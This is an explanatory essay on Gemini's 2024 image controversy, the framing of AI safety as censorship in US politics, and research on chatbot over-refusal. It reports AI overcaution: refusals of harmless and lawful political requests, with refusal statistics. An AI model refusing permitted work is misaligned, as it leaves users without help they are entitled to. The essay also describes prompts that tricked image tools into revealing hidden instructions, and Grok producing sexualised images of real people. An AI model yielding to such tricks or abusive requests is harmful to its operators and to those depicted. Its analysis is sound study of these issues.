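The evidence that Gemini rewrote users' prompts is strong but indirect. About two weeks before the pause, AI specialist Peter Gostev published a prompt that made Gemini reveal the text it was sending to the image model. He found that Gemini explicitly added ethnicities, according to Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*. Another user asked for an image of the founders of Fairchild Semiconductor. In a screenshot reproduced by Know Your Meme, Gemini declined to draw them but offered a description with "the diverse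 ethnicities and genders you mentioned", although the user had mentioned none. A chatbot receives its hidden instructions and the user's message as one stretch of text, so Gemini may have mixed up the two.

A Tom's Guide reporter asked for people from medieval England in ImageFX, another Google tool that used the Imagen 2 image model but without Gemini in between, and got historically plausible pictures. The fault was therefore probably in what Gemini sent to the image model.

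None of this is proof, because chatbots make things up, including about their own instructions. An essay from the Australian Academy of the Humanities concludes that the pictures give "pretty strong hints" of rewriting, and that assessment seems about right.

### The bias Google was trying to correct

Image models learn from huge numbers of captioned pictures, and they tend to produce the most typical match for a request. This can exaggerate an imbalance in the training pictures. If eight in ten images captioned "CEO" show white men, for example, a model asked for a CEO may draw a white man nearly every time.

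Image generators did produce stereotyped pictures. According to the Academy's essay, OpenAI's DALL·E 2 produced white men 97% of the time for prompts such as "CEO" or "director". Robertson cites a Washington Post investigation in which "a productive person" was white in every picture and male in almost all of them, while "a person at social services" was consistently a person of colour. DALL·E drew only men for "builder" and only women for "flight attendant", according to Popular Science.

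Safety filters on the training data can add to such biases. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that the company found this unexpected side effect with pictures of women.

Companies also have a commercial reason to want variety. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* points out that a chatbot often has no information about who is using it. If a user in Lagos asks for a picture of a doctor, offering several kinds of doctor makes it more likely that one will suit her.

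OpenAI had earlier announced a change to DALL·E 2 to correct this bias, as part of its safety work. The change dates from 18 July 2022, according to ForkLog's *OpenAI reduces bias and enhances safety in DALL-E 2*. When a prompt left out race and gender, the software added words such as "African", "Asian" or "Latin", according to the Academy's essay.

That condition works for "a firefighter" but not for historical prompts. "A German soldier in 1943" doesn't specify a race either, so a rule that only checks whether race is mentioned would treat both prompts the same way. The software also has to account for the date and country, which largely determine what race the soldier would have been.

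Some image requests have no single right answer. Sweden has women of many ethnic backgrounds, so four pictures of "a Swedish woman" could reasonably include someone who isn't white, but it is odd if none are white. A company that fills in unstated details has to choose a mix of people, and any mix will look wrong to somebody.

OpenAI published a warning about this type of failure four months before Gemini's pictures spread, so Google's engineers could have known about it. In its DALL·E 3 document, OpenAI wrote that automatically rewriting a prompt can change its meaning and may not match what the user wants. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human characteristics to nonhuman things.

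### Google's two explanations

Raghavan gave two causes. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" over time, treating harmless prompts as sensitive and refusing them.

The missing exceptions explain the images of soldiers and senators well, while the excess caution explains refusals that had nothing to do with white people. When the Associated Press tested Gemini on 23 February, it declined to make images about the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests or Tiananmen Square, and one reply cited the "trivialization of sensitive topics".

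Raghavan wrote that Google did not want Gemini to refuse images of any particular group, and gave "a white veterinarian with a dog" as a request that should work. He didn't explain why Gemini would draw a Chinese couple but refuse to draw a white one, when general caution about race should have led it to refuse both.

Gemini may have picked up the difference in training. If Google's training examples of racist requests often insisted on white people, the model could have learned to treat the word "white" as a sign of a racist request. Nobody would have decided on unequal treatment by race, but users whose requests Gemini refused were treated unequally all the same. This explanation is a guess, and only someone with access to the training data could check it.

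### Ideology, a crude fix, haste or fear of bad publicity

Many critics thought Google had done it on purpose. Musk called it "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming". Pirate Wires' *Google's AI Is an Anti-White Lunatic* made the most specific case, citing hundreds of queries. According to the article, Gemini made mostly white settings multiracial but left traditionally non-white settings alone, and it favoured some minorities over others. If that is accurate, it counts against an innocent explanation, because a neutral rule about variety would also have put white people into pictures of Zulu warriors. But the article infers its hierarchy from users' informal queries, which are weak evidence for such a precise claim. The requests for couples, which changed one word at a time, are a better test, though they concern refusals and not the mix of people in the pictures.

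BGR's *Google Gemini Product Lead's Resurfaced Tweets May Explain The Chatbot's 'Forced Diversity'* describes how critics also dug up old posts by Jack Krawczyk, the manager in charge of Gemini. A manager's opinions on social media are poor evidence of what instructions his team wrote. In a more informative official statement, Krawczyk said that Google designed the feature to "reflect our global user base" and would keep doing so for open-ended requests. People who dislike the variety are therefore right that Google chose it deliberately.

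Gemini's pictures of Black Nazis served no obvious progressive cause. Its pictures of Black and Native American senators hid the fact that women and minorities were shut out of the Senate, which an anti-racist would not want to hide. Albergotti, who covered the story for Semafor, concluded that nobody at Google had set out to produce such pictures and that an attempt to reduce bias had gone wrong.

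John L., whose images of soldiers did much to start the outcry, thought so too. He wrote on X that he supported diverse representation and that Google's mistake was failing to do it "in a nuanced way". Dave Willner, who had recently been head of trust and safety at OpenAI, gave Platformer a similar assessment. He said the intervention "wasn't exactly elegant" and that the tool needed to depict accurately both history and a present in which not every CEO is a white man. He thought the problem could be solved with a lot of work, which Google's staff "probably weren't given resources to do correctly in the time available". OpenAI had used the same technique, so Willner understood the difficulty well but also had some reason to be charitable, and he was guessing about Google's resources.

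There is independent evidence that Google was in a hurry. In 2022 its researchers decided not to release a public demonstration of the first Imagen, partly because of concerns about bias, but Google rushed to catch up after ChatGPT came out. Co-founder Sergey Brin said the pictures were "mostly due to not thorough testing".

According to a later Wired account, summarised in Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025), employees who tested the image generator before its release found that the prompt "rapist" tended to produce dark-skinned people. A former employee said they asked for more time and urged the product team to block pictures of people altogether. If this is right, Google knew that its image model had a serious racial bias and released the feature anyway. Haste can explain why nobody caught the images of soldiers, but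 not why the mistakes mostly went in one direction.

Fear of bad publicity may explain that. In 2015 Google Photos labelled a picture of two Black people as gorillas. Google then stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla, and the block was still in place in 2024. A company with that history will test hard for insults to Black people, and it may not occur to anyone to test a request for a white couple. Fear of bad publicity could also explain Gemini's refusal to draw Tiananmen Square, whereas progressive ideology doesn't.

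These explanations can all be partly true. Google probably wanted variety both to correct a real bias and to protect its reputation, then added it crudely and tested mainly for mistakes like those that had embarrassed it before. That would produce lopsided errors without any plan to erase white people. A hidden instruction to refuse white couples would disprove this account, but none of the critics produced one.

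The written answers need a separate explanation because no image model was involved. Brin conceded the critics' point that the model "leans left in many cases", but said that this was not intentional and that the company didn't know why. He added that rival chatbots would also give some answers that seemed far left if people tested them thoroughly. Measuring such a slant takes many questions and a fair way of scoring the answers, so a few screenshots aren't enough.

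### What the episode can show about AI safety

Whatever Google's motives were, critics were right that it chose how to depict people and applied that choice by altering users' requests without showing them the changes. Someone who typed "a medieval British king" could not see the prompt that Imagen 2 received. If Gemini had shown the rewritten prompt under each picture, users could have spotted the problem on the first day and switched the additions off.

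Hidden instructions can promote any political view. Platformer mentions chatbots from the right-wing platform Gab with explicit instructions to deny the Holocaust. Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, used Gemini's refusal to draw a man in Tiananmen Square to argue for open models that users can control, according to VentureBeat. Open models would let people avoid Google's choices, but also remove protections against fake pornography of real women.

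Users still learn about these instructions mostly by tricking the tools into revealing them. In November 2025, Willison described a prompt that got Google's later image tool, Nano Banana, to draw what appeared to be part of its hidden instructions, spelled out in fridge magnets.

The episode provides very little evidence about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Google was trying to reduce bias and avoid giving offence. Finding out whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, or can evade the people running it, requires tests of those abilities. People understandably connect the episode with catastrophic risk, though. Krawczyk, a Google manager, described the repair as part of "the alignment process", and in the same week Google DeepMind announced a new organisation called AI Safety and Alignment.

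The events of February 2024 gave people good reason to doubt Google's claims about its own products, but not to doubt warnings from outside researchers. If anything, Google's inability to foresee what its image generator would draw should make people more worried about what it builds next.

Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, thought the argument about "woke" pictures was a passing fad. He was more concerned that one of the most capable AI companies had given its model an instruction and got a result it did not anticipate. The episode supports the worry about control only a little. Gemini seems to have applied a badly designed rule too widely, and Google switched the feature off about two days after complaints surged, whereas the most serious warnings are about systems that their makers could not switch off.

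## How did AI safety come to be called censorship in politics?

American conservatives had accused social media companies of censorship for years before chatbots became popular, and they then made the same accusation about AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the argument in June 2023, eight months before Gemini generated images of Black German soldiers. By the summer of 2025, the vice president and the commerce secretary had repeated some version of it, and a presidential order had included one.

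The censorship argument is strongest against rules about opinions. Politicians have since used it against other measures, including tests for dangerous capabilities, where it is much weaker.

### Andreessen's argument

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) discussed five fears about AI. One was that harmful chatbot output would ruin society, which he summed up as "If the murder robots don't get us, the hate speech and misinformation will." He wrote that he'd had a "front row seat" for the same fight over social media, and he had been on Facebook's board since 2008.

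1. Every service that publishes or generates speech will restrict some of it. Andreessen accepts this, and notes that nearly every society forbids child pornography and incitement to violence.
2. Restrictions spread. Once a company has a system for removing even "egregiously terrible" content, officials and activists demand that it remove more. He calls this slippery slope "an inevitability".
3. The same demands have moved from social media to AI, where people worry about "algorithmic bias" as well as misinformation.
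4. The people who want these rules belong to a narrow group, America's coastal elites, and most of the world doesn't share their values.
5. AI will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world", so rules about what it may say will matter far more than rules about posts.

If all this is true, the few people who define "safe" will have great power over what everyone else reads and thinks, even if they mean well. Suppose a woman wants to know whether her town should take in more refugees. In 2015 she would have searched the web, and if Facebook had deleted an argument, she could have found it on another site. In 2030 she may ask a single assistant, which also summarises her news and drafts her letter to the council. If it has been trained to leave out an argument, she won't know the argument is missing, so she won't look for it elsewhere or complain, as someone can when Facebook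 deletes their post.

Every service restricts something. The claim that restrictions spread is partly about the past and partly a prediction, and on social media they did spread for a while. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that Covid-19 was man-made. It dropped the rule in May, when President Biden ordered an inquiry into the origin of the virus. In September 2025 Google's parent company told Congress that Biden officials had pressed it about Covid videos that broke none of its rules.

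Andreessen's prediction that restrictions on content would inevitably grow has held up badly. Musk cut back moderation after buying Twitter in 2022, and Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking programme in January 2025. Andreessen also predicted that AI will stand between people and most of what they read, which looks more plausible now than it did in 2023.

Andreessen's claim that the social media fight has moved to AI is half right. OpenAI did have rules on hate and "culture war" topics, but his essay gives no example of a chatbot suppressing an opinion. The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, doubted that the people worried about AI were the same people who wanted speech codes. He cited Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that AI could kill everyone and who, Jacobs wrote, "ain't exactly woke". Jacobs also argued that the possibility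 of abusing a rule can't be a reason to have none, "else we could have no laws at all".

According to Gordon (2023) in Fortune, Andreessen also claimed that efforts to control what AI can say are unpopular. He cited no survey about chatbots, and public support surely depends on the rule, since hardly anyone wants a chatbot to help plan a shooting.

In the June essay, Andreessen distinguished the fear of extinction from the fear of offensive output. He called the people who fear extinction a cult, and reserved the charge of censorship for those who wanted to control what chatbots say. He also reported that the people worried about extinction disliked sharing a name with the others and had proposed calling their subject "AI notkilleveryoneism". Four months later, he combined the two. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes a passage that lists "existential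 risk" and "trust and safety" among the names of a single "mass demoralization campaign" lasting six decades. This grouping puts a biologist who tests whether a chatbot can help make a virus in the same campaign as a moderator who deletes insults.

### Congress and the vice president

Republicans in Congress already believed that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects American computer networks and elections, had turned to policing speech. CISA had passed reports of false election posts to social media companies. A Senate Commerce Committee document calls CISA an "unaccountable censorship agency" and says that "anti-free speech bureaucrats" now have their sights on AI. It asks members of Congress to remember CISA when they consider creating agencies for AI.

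This is Andreessen's slippery-slope argument applied to government, and it explains why a critic might distrust even an institute that only tests for bioweapons. Courts never settled whether CISA had broken the law. In June 2024 the Supreme Court threw out a case against it and other federal bodies because the plaintiffs couldn't link the deletions they complained about to anything officials had done.

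In December 2024 the Republican-controlled House Judiciary Committee made a similar case about AI in a staff report called *Censorship's Next Frontier*. The report treated the Biden administration's efforts to get developers to reduce bias and misleading output as an attempt to control speech through private companies. The following March the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, wrote to 16 technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and demanded their communications with the Biden administration.

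The committee was right to ask about the government's role. A company makes an editorial choice when it trains its chatbot to avoid insults, but it is censorship if an official threatens the company into doing so. The Biden administration had said publicly that it wanted less biased AI, but that alone isn't a threat. Jordan was looking for evidence of coercion when he sent his letters, and they didn't show that any had taken place.

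Vice President J.D. Vance, who as a senator had signed the letter complaining about Gemini, made the argument to heads of government at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had not come to talk about AI safety and promised that nobody would turn American AI into "a tool for authoritarian censorship" (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). Adamson and Madhani (2025) described the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks.

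He also used social media as an example. He complained about the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to deal with illegal content and wider risks. He distinguished between two things a government might do in the name of safety: stop a predator from reaching a child online, or stop an adult from reading an opinion that "the government thinks is misinformation". He then turned to AI and recalled image generators that had made George Washington black and America's First World War soldiers women.

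Vance drew a good distinction between protecting children and policing opinion, but he didn't apply it to AI safety. He said that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", a phrase that covers both tests for weapons and rules about opinions. He blamed "governments, businesses and nonprofit organizations" for pushing social agendas through AI, but his example came from a business, Google. Nobody has produced evidence that a government told Google to diversify its pictures.

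### Two institutes drop "safety"

Three days after the Paris speech, Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced that the country's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, with a new team to work on criminal misuse. When it opened in November 2023, it was the world's first such institute with public backing, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. The government said the renamed institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks. Fortune (2025) noted that Kyle's remarks about unleashing AI closely resembled Vance's.

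It is hard to tell how much changed besides the name. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, said it had focused on security "from the start". Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected existing work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. But The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Kyle had said the work "won't change", while his own department had announced that the institute would no longer focus on bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was among those concerned.

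A narrower remit answers part of the censorship charge, because an institute that tests whether a model can help make a nerve agent, and does not deal with opinions, is harder to mistake for a speech regulator. But the change is worse for people harmed by biased software, such as job applicants. Their injury has nothing to do with free speech, yet the government put "bias" and "freedom of speech" in the same phrase and set both aside.

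In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the department's announcement, he complained that national security had long served as a cover for "censorship and regulations". He added that "these standards" would no longer limit innovators.

The old institute had no regulatory power and tested models under voluntary agreements with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. FedScoop reported that the renamed body's main role appeared to be "more or less the same", since it would still evaluate the capabilities and vulnerabilities of AI systems and act as the industry's main contact in government. Lutnick probably objected to the word "safety" and to the Biden administration's other aims, not to testing models for dangerous abilities, since it would be strange for him to keep the evaluations if they had been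 a cover for censorship.

### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an order that restricts which large language models federal agencies may buy. According to the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), a model must meet two conditions:

- Truth-seeking. It must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
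- Ideological neutrality. It must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can easily see them.

Agencies must write these conditions into new contracts. If a company breaks them and doesn't fix the violation within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the company for removing the model. The order allows exceptions for national security systems.

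The order's first example describes Gemini without naming it. Trump writes that "one major AI model" changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings because its developer had trained it to put DEI ahead of accuracy. A second example, a refusal to make pictures celebrating white people's achievements, resembles the complaints about Gemini's refusals, but the order attributes it to another model.

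The pictures were real, but hidden instructions are a more likely cause than training. This affects the remedy, because a company can publish hidden instructions much more easily than it can explain what a model has learned from billions of examples.

The order allows that remedy. A company can satisfy the neutrality condition by disclosing its system prompt (the hidden instructions), its specifications or its test results, and agencies should avoid asking for the model's inner workings where they can. If Google had sold Gemini to an agency under these terms, it could have kept the instruction to show a range of people as long as users could easily find that instruction. Google would still have had to stop Gemini from drawing women as US senators of the 1800s, because the truth-seeking condition requires historical accuracy. These requirements are sensible, and people who dislike the order's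 title could support them.

The White House's budget office issued the detailed guidance on 11 December 2025, in a memo called *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. It gave agencies until March 2026 to update their buying procedures. Agencies had to obtain, at a minimum, a company's acceptable use rules, a summary of how the model works and was tested, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. The memo mostly required documents and set no passing score for neutrality.

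### Is a neutrality test censorship too?

Critics of the order say the Trump administration is now doing what it accused its predecessor of doing. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, urged AI companies to resist the order on those grounds soon after Trump signed it. Because officials decide what counts as ideology and companies want federal contracts, the safest course for a company is to avoid anything that might annoy those officials.

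The order's definition of DEI partly supports this objection. The definition includes the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Social scientists disagree about how much these concepts explain, and a chatbot can describe that disagreement fairly. But a developer may decide that its model should say as little as possible about them. The order does not name any conservative dogma, although its general wording would cover one.

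Whoever judges a chatbot's answers may also see a conflict between truthfulness and neutrality. Joe Biden won the 2020 election, but Trump maintains that he himself won. An agency head whom Trump can fire at will would have to decide whether a chatbot's plain statement that Biden won is truthful or partisan.

The administration answers in the order itself that the government should hesitate to regulate AI models "in the private marketplace" but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. It is arguing that a customer who refuses to buy a product isn't censoring its maker. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) goes further, claiming that Trump is "protecting Americans from biased AI outputs". Most Americans don't use the government's chatbots, so the order could protect them only if it changed the ones they do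 use.

In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not require American charities to adopt a policy against prostitution in return for money to fight AIDS. The justices held that the government may decide what its money pays for but may not use it to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. By that reasoning, an agency can require a neutral assistant for its own staff, but it would have a weaker case if the company had to change its public chatbot to keep the contract. A large developer can build a separate version for government, while a small one might find it cheaper to change the model for all its users.

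Andreessen's slippery-slope argument applies here too. A rule against obvious falsehoods in government software is narrow, but a later official could widen it. The written rules are mild so far, but how officials treat a company they dislike will matter more.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the terms of a contract worth up to $200 million. The terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved, but the Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. In a January memo on AI, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told his department not to use models with ideological "tuning" and, in the next sentence, to use models free from company rules that might limit lawful military applications. He was treating company limits on military use as the same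 kind of problem as ideological bias in a model's answers.

Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and called it a "woke" company. Hegseth said he would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for publicly criticising the government's contracting position, which would violate the First Amendment. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case.

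The Pentagon had a serious argument that Dario Amodei should not have a say in lawful military decisions, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Andreessen has a similar worry about a small group writing rules for everyone. But Anthropic's limits restricted what the military could do with a product and suppressed nobody's opinion. The Pentagon could also have bought from another company, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon the same night. Trying to cut Anthropic off from other customers went well beyond choosing a supplier. The clearest finding of government retaliation against speech in this dispute is against the administration that had promised to end AI censorship, though the finding is preliminary.

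### Grok and the regulators

Around the same time, users of Musk's social network X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok produced large numbers of sexualised pictures of real women, and some of children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot. On 12 January 2026 the British media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X, and the European Commission followed two weeks later. Musk said the British government wanted "any excuse for censorship".

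This is a very weak defence of the pictures. They harm the women whom strangers have undressed by computer, and blocking such pictures keeps no one from hearing an opinion. Andreessen himself lists child pornography among the things that almost every society forbids. In May 2025, Trump had signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Musk's own company also gave way, and by mid-January it had said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

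The censorship charge is stronger against one possible penalty, blocking X altogether, which British ministers said they would support if Ofcom chose it. A block would have cut millions of people off from lawful political argument because of one feature. A regulator who wants to avoid the accusation can order the company to fix the feature and leave the rest of the site alone.

In September 2026, David Sacks applied the word "censorship" to Amodei's plan for independent evaluators inside AI companies, a use even further removed from what chatbots say. Whether he is right depends on what the evaluators may examine and what they may block. Evaluators who only check whether a model can break into a computer network have no control over what it says in conversation, but if they could delay a release because of "harmful output", with no definition of harm, they might well end up influencing the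 model's politics.

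## Do safety measures in chatbots suppress lawful speech?

Safety measures in chatbots do suppress lawful speech, though less than they used to. Chatbots have refused harmless questions over a single alarming word, and have declined to write political posts that anyone may lawfully publish. In the United States and Europe, companies have usually decided for themselves what their chatbots refuse. In China, the law requires companies to keep their chatbots within the government's political limits, and officials treat this as part of safety.

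### What counts as censorship

Censorship, strictly speaking, is a government's use of its power to stop people from saying or reading something. In everyday speech the word also covers a private company's refusal to publish or write something. A chatbot might avoid a subject for any of these reasons:

- State compulsion. A law or an official order forbids the content, and the company faces punishment if its chatbot produces it.
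- State pressure. No law forbids the content, but an official threatens the company with an investigation or a lost contract.
- Editorial choice. The company decides for itself, perhaps out of principle or because it fears bad publicity.

A chatbot's refusal is censorship in the strict sense if the government compelled or pressured the company to block the answer, but not if the company made its own editorial choice, even though the user sees the same refusal. Calling a rule censorship doesn't settle whether it is justified. A law against publishing nerve-agent recipes would be state compulsion, and hardly anyone would object to it.

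A frustrated user's options depend on who made the rule. The First Amendment restrains the American government, not private companies, so a user cannot sue OpenAI under it for declining to write a poem, but she can try another chatbot or write the poem herself. If the rule resulted from an official's threat, OpenAI could go to court. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* (2025) points to a 2024 case in which the National Rifle Association accused a New York regulator of pressuring insurers to drop it. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies to punish speech.

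Government pressure on AI companies is hard to see from outside. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general demanded explanations from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after some chatbots put Trump last when asked to rank recent presidents on antisemitism. Such a demand can change what a chatbot says even if it would fail in court, because the easiest way for a company to avoid another one is to stop its chatbot from ranking presidents. Users would then assume that the company had made an editorial choice.

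Some free-speech advocates object to the voluntary rules too. FIRE, an American free-speech group, uses "Preemptive Safetyism" to mean treating some speech as inherently harmful and blocking it before anyone creates it. When a moderator deletes a post, its author still has the text, but when a chatbot refuses a request, the user has to write the text without help or go without it. This is a much larger obstacle for someone working in her third language than for a fluent writer.

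### Harmless requests

Researchers have measured over-refusal, the refusal of safe requests, since 2023. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) used 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as where to buy a can of coke, and graded the replies by hand. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%. It wouldn't explain how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%.

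Röttger and colleagues attributed the refusals to oversensitivity to particular words. Llama 2's original hidden instructions made it refuse more often. Without them, it fully refused only 14% of the safe questions, and Meta dropped them after the criticism. But a model that rarely refuses can also have few safeguards. A model from the French company Mistral refused almost none of the safe questions, and it also complied with some of the most dangerous requests in a matching set.

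A later test, OR-Bench, has 80,000 harmless prompts that look toxic. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) applied OR-Bench's approach to small models that an office can run on its own computers, and found that they refused more often when the prompt gave a criminal-law context. Defence lawyers have to ask about stabbings and drug deals, so explaining their lawful reason for asking could make the model less useful to them.

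*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), the widest recent comparison, tested 21 models that anyone can download. On OR-Bench, the models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless prompts. A model's refusal rate on these prompts was almost uncorrelated with how often it complied with harmful requests (the correlation was −0.03). The model that refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts still complied with 11.70% of the harmful ones, while a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family refused only 0.80% of the harmless prompts and complied with 0.16% of the harmful ones. A developer can therefore reduce needless refusals without making a model more dangerous.

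Al Hasan and Biswas also found that rules meant to protect minorities can silence them. When a user wrote that Judaism was his heritage and that he was proud to be Jewish, Llama 3 refused to respond on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory. A slightly later version refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. The graders were two other AI models, but they agreed closely on which replies were refusals. The results come from fairly old downloadable models, so they don't show how often the leading chatbots of late 2026 refuse.

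### Why an accurate filter annoys people

A filter can be right nearly all the time and still be wrong in most of its refusals. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. (These figures are illustrative. Companies rarely publish the real ones.)

| | Requests | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
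| Harmful | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,940 | 989,060 |

The filter makes the right decision on about 99% of requests, but 9,990 of its 10,940 refusals, or 91%, are mistakes. Harmless requests are so common that the 1% it wrongly refuses far outnumber all the harmful requests. Even if it wrongly refused only one in a thousand harmless requests, it would still make 999 mistaken refusals and 950 correct ones.

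Someone who sends 20 harmless requests a day would get a mistaken refusal about once every five days. In practice, the mistakes are concentrated among people whose work involves alarming words, such as nurses, crime novelists and security engineers. They post screenshots of these refusals. People who are correctly refused, such as someone asking for a bomb recipe, have little reason to do the same, so the public mostly sees the filter's mistakes.

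The filter's value depends on what it stops. If the 950 correct refusals kept people from building biological weapons, they would justify irritating 9,990 users, but if they only prevented rude poems, the filter would do more harm than good.

### Political requests

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, has published two studies of how chatbots handle lawful but controversial requests. One of them, *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2024), found that AI companies' rules on hate speech and misinformation fell short of international human rights standards. According to an extract in The Volokh Conspiracy, the chatbots refused more than 40% of the prompts. They would often argue one side of an issue but not the other, though the evidence for this was anecdotal.

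The second study, *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI Models* (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues, 2025), sent 64 prompts to each of eight models. Some prompts asked for the arguments behind a view, such as that Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory. Others asked for a Facebook post promoting a view. The table gives the share each model accepted.

| Model | Arguments | Facebook posts | All, 2025 | All, 2024 |
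|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 100% | 93% | 95% | not tested |
| Mistral, Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | not tested |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek, V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | not tested |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 | 75% | 40% | 53% | not tested |

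Models from all three companies covered by both studies refused fewer requests in the second. The set of prompts grew between the two, so the comparison is rough, but Anthropic's model had refused every request for a Facebook post in 2024, and the change in prompts alone is unlikely to explain such a large shift. By 2025 every Western model would explain every view it was asked about, and the only remaining reluctance was to write propaganda for the user.

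That reluctance may be deliberate. Anthropic says that since early 2024 it has trained its models to refuse to write rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views" or serve as political advertising. A company can reasonably decide not to provide free political propaganda, but it is still declining to help with lawful speech. The refusal hurts a campaigner who cannot afford a copywriter more than a party that employs several.

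The same researchers ranked the companies on their wider attitude to free speech, and xAI's Grok ranked first with 65% of the available points. Their prompts left out anything illegal, so the ranking didn't measure what else a permissive chatbot might do, and within months Grok was generating altered photographs that made women appear undressed.

Counting refusals can also miss cases in which a chatbot writes something other than what the user asked for. Greene and Shapiro (2025), in *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools*, turned news headlines into opinion questions and asked models for posts answering yes and posts answering no. No model refused outright. But when asked for a "no", OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek both wrote a "yes" 22% of the time. When asked for a "yes", GPT wrote a "no" 11% of the time and DeepSeek 13%. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, judged which side each post took.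 The rates varied a lot by topic, which suggests that the companies' choices had some effect. Models also tend to be agreeable, which may partly explain why they switched to "yes" more often than to "no".

The Oversight Board, which rules on disputes over content on Meta's platforms, asked ten models for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. The models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, 2026). The Board sent the requests from Australia, where the restrictive laws don't apply. Gemini 3 Pro responded to a request for a flyer against the king of Thailand by saying it could not produce content that broke Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy.

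Caution about violence doesn't explain the gap. The Oversight Board's *Prompt Refusal Rates By Model, Violent Material Prompts Only* (2026) shows that the models refused most requests to satirise or justify violence, whichever country was involved. The Board used few prompts and couldn't determine the cause. Companies may have trained their models to respect local laws, or the models may have learned the pattern from their training text. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* describes a separate university study which found that American models can absorb a government's influence from text in other languages. If that happened here, a Thai law is limiting what an Australian can get a chatbot to write, possibly without anyone at Google intending it.

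### Political slant

A chatbot can answer every question and still favour one side. Researchers disagree about how to measure this bias, and the results depend heavily on who grades the answers.

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed 10,007 Americans anonymised answers from 24 models to 30 political questions, side by side, and collected 180,126 ratings. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned toward Democratic views, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Respondents saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's as the most neutral, a year after the scandal over Gemini's pictures. On 18 of the 30 questions, they saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. A simple instruction to be neutral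 reduced the perceived slant.

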